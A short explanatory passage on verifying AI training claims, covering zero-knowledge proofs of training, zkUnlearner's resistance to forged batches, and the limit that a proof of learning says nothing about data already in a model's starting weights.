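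Most companies won't hand over their weights and data so that others can check how a model was trained. A *zero-knowledge proof* would let a developer prove that it followed a stated training procedure without revealing either. *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training* (2023) notes that general-purpose versions take impractically long to generate and proposes a more specialised design. *zkUnlearner* (2025) applies the idea to unlearning and is designed to resist forged batches in particular.

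Even a valid record covers only the training it describes. Suliman and colleagues point out that a proof of learning shows which data a developer used only if the starting weights were random. If the developer started from a model already trained on the disputed data, every step in the log could be genuine without the data ever appearing in it.
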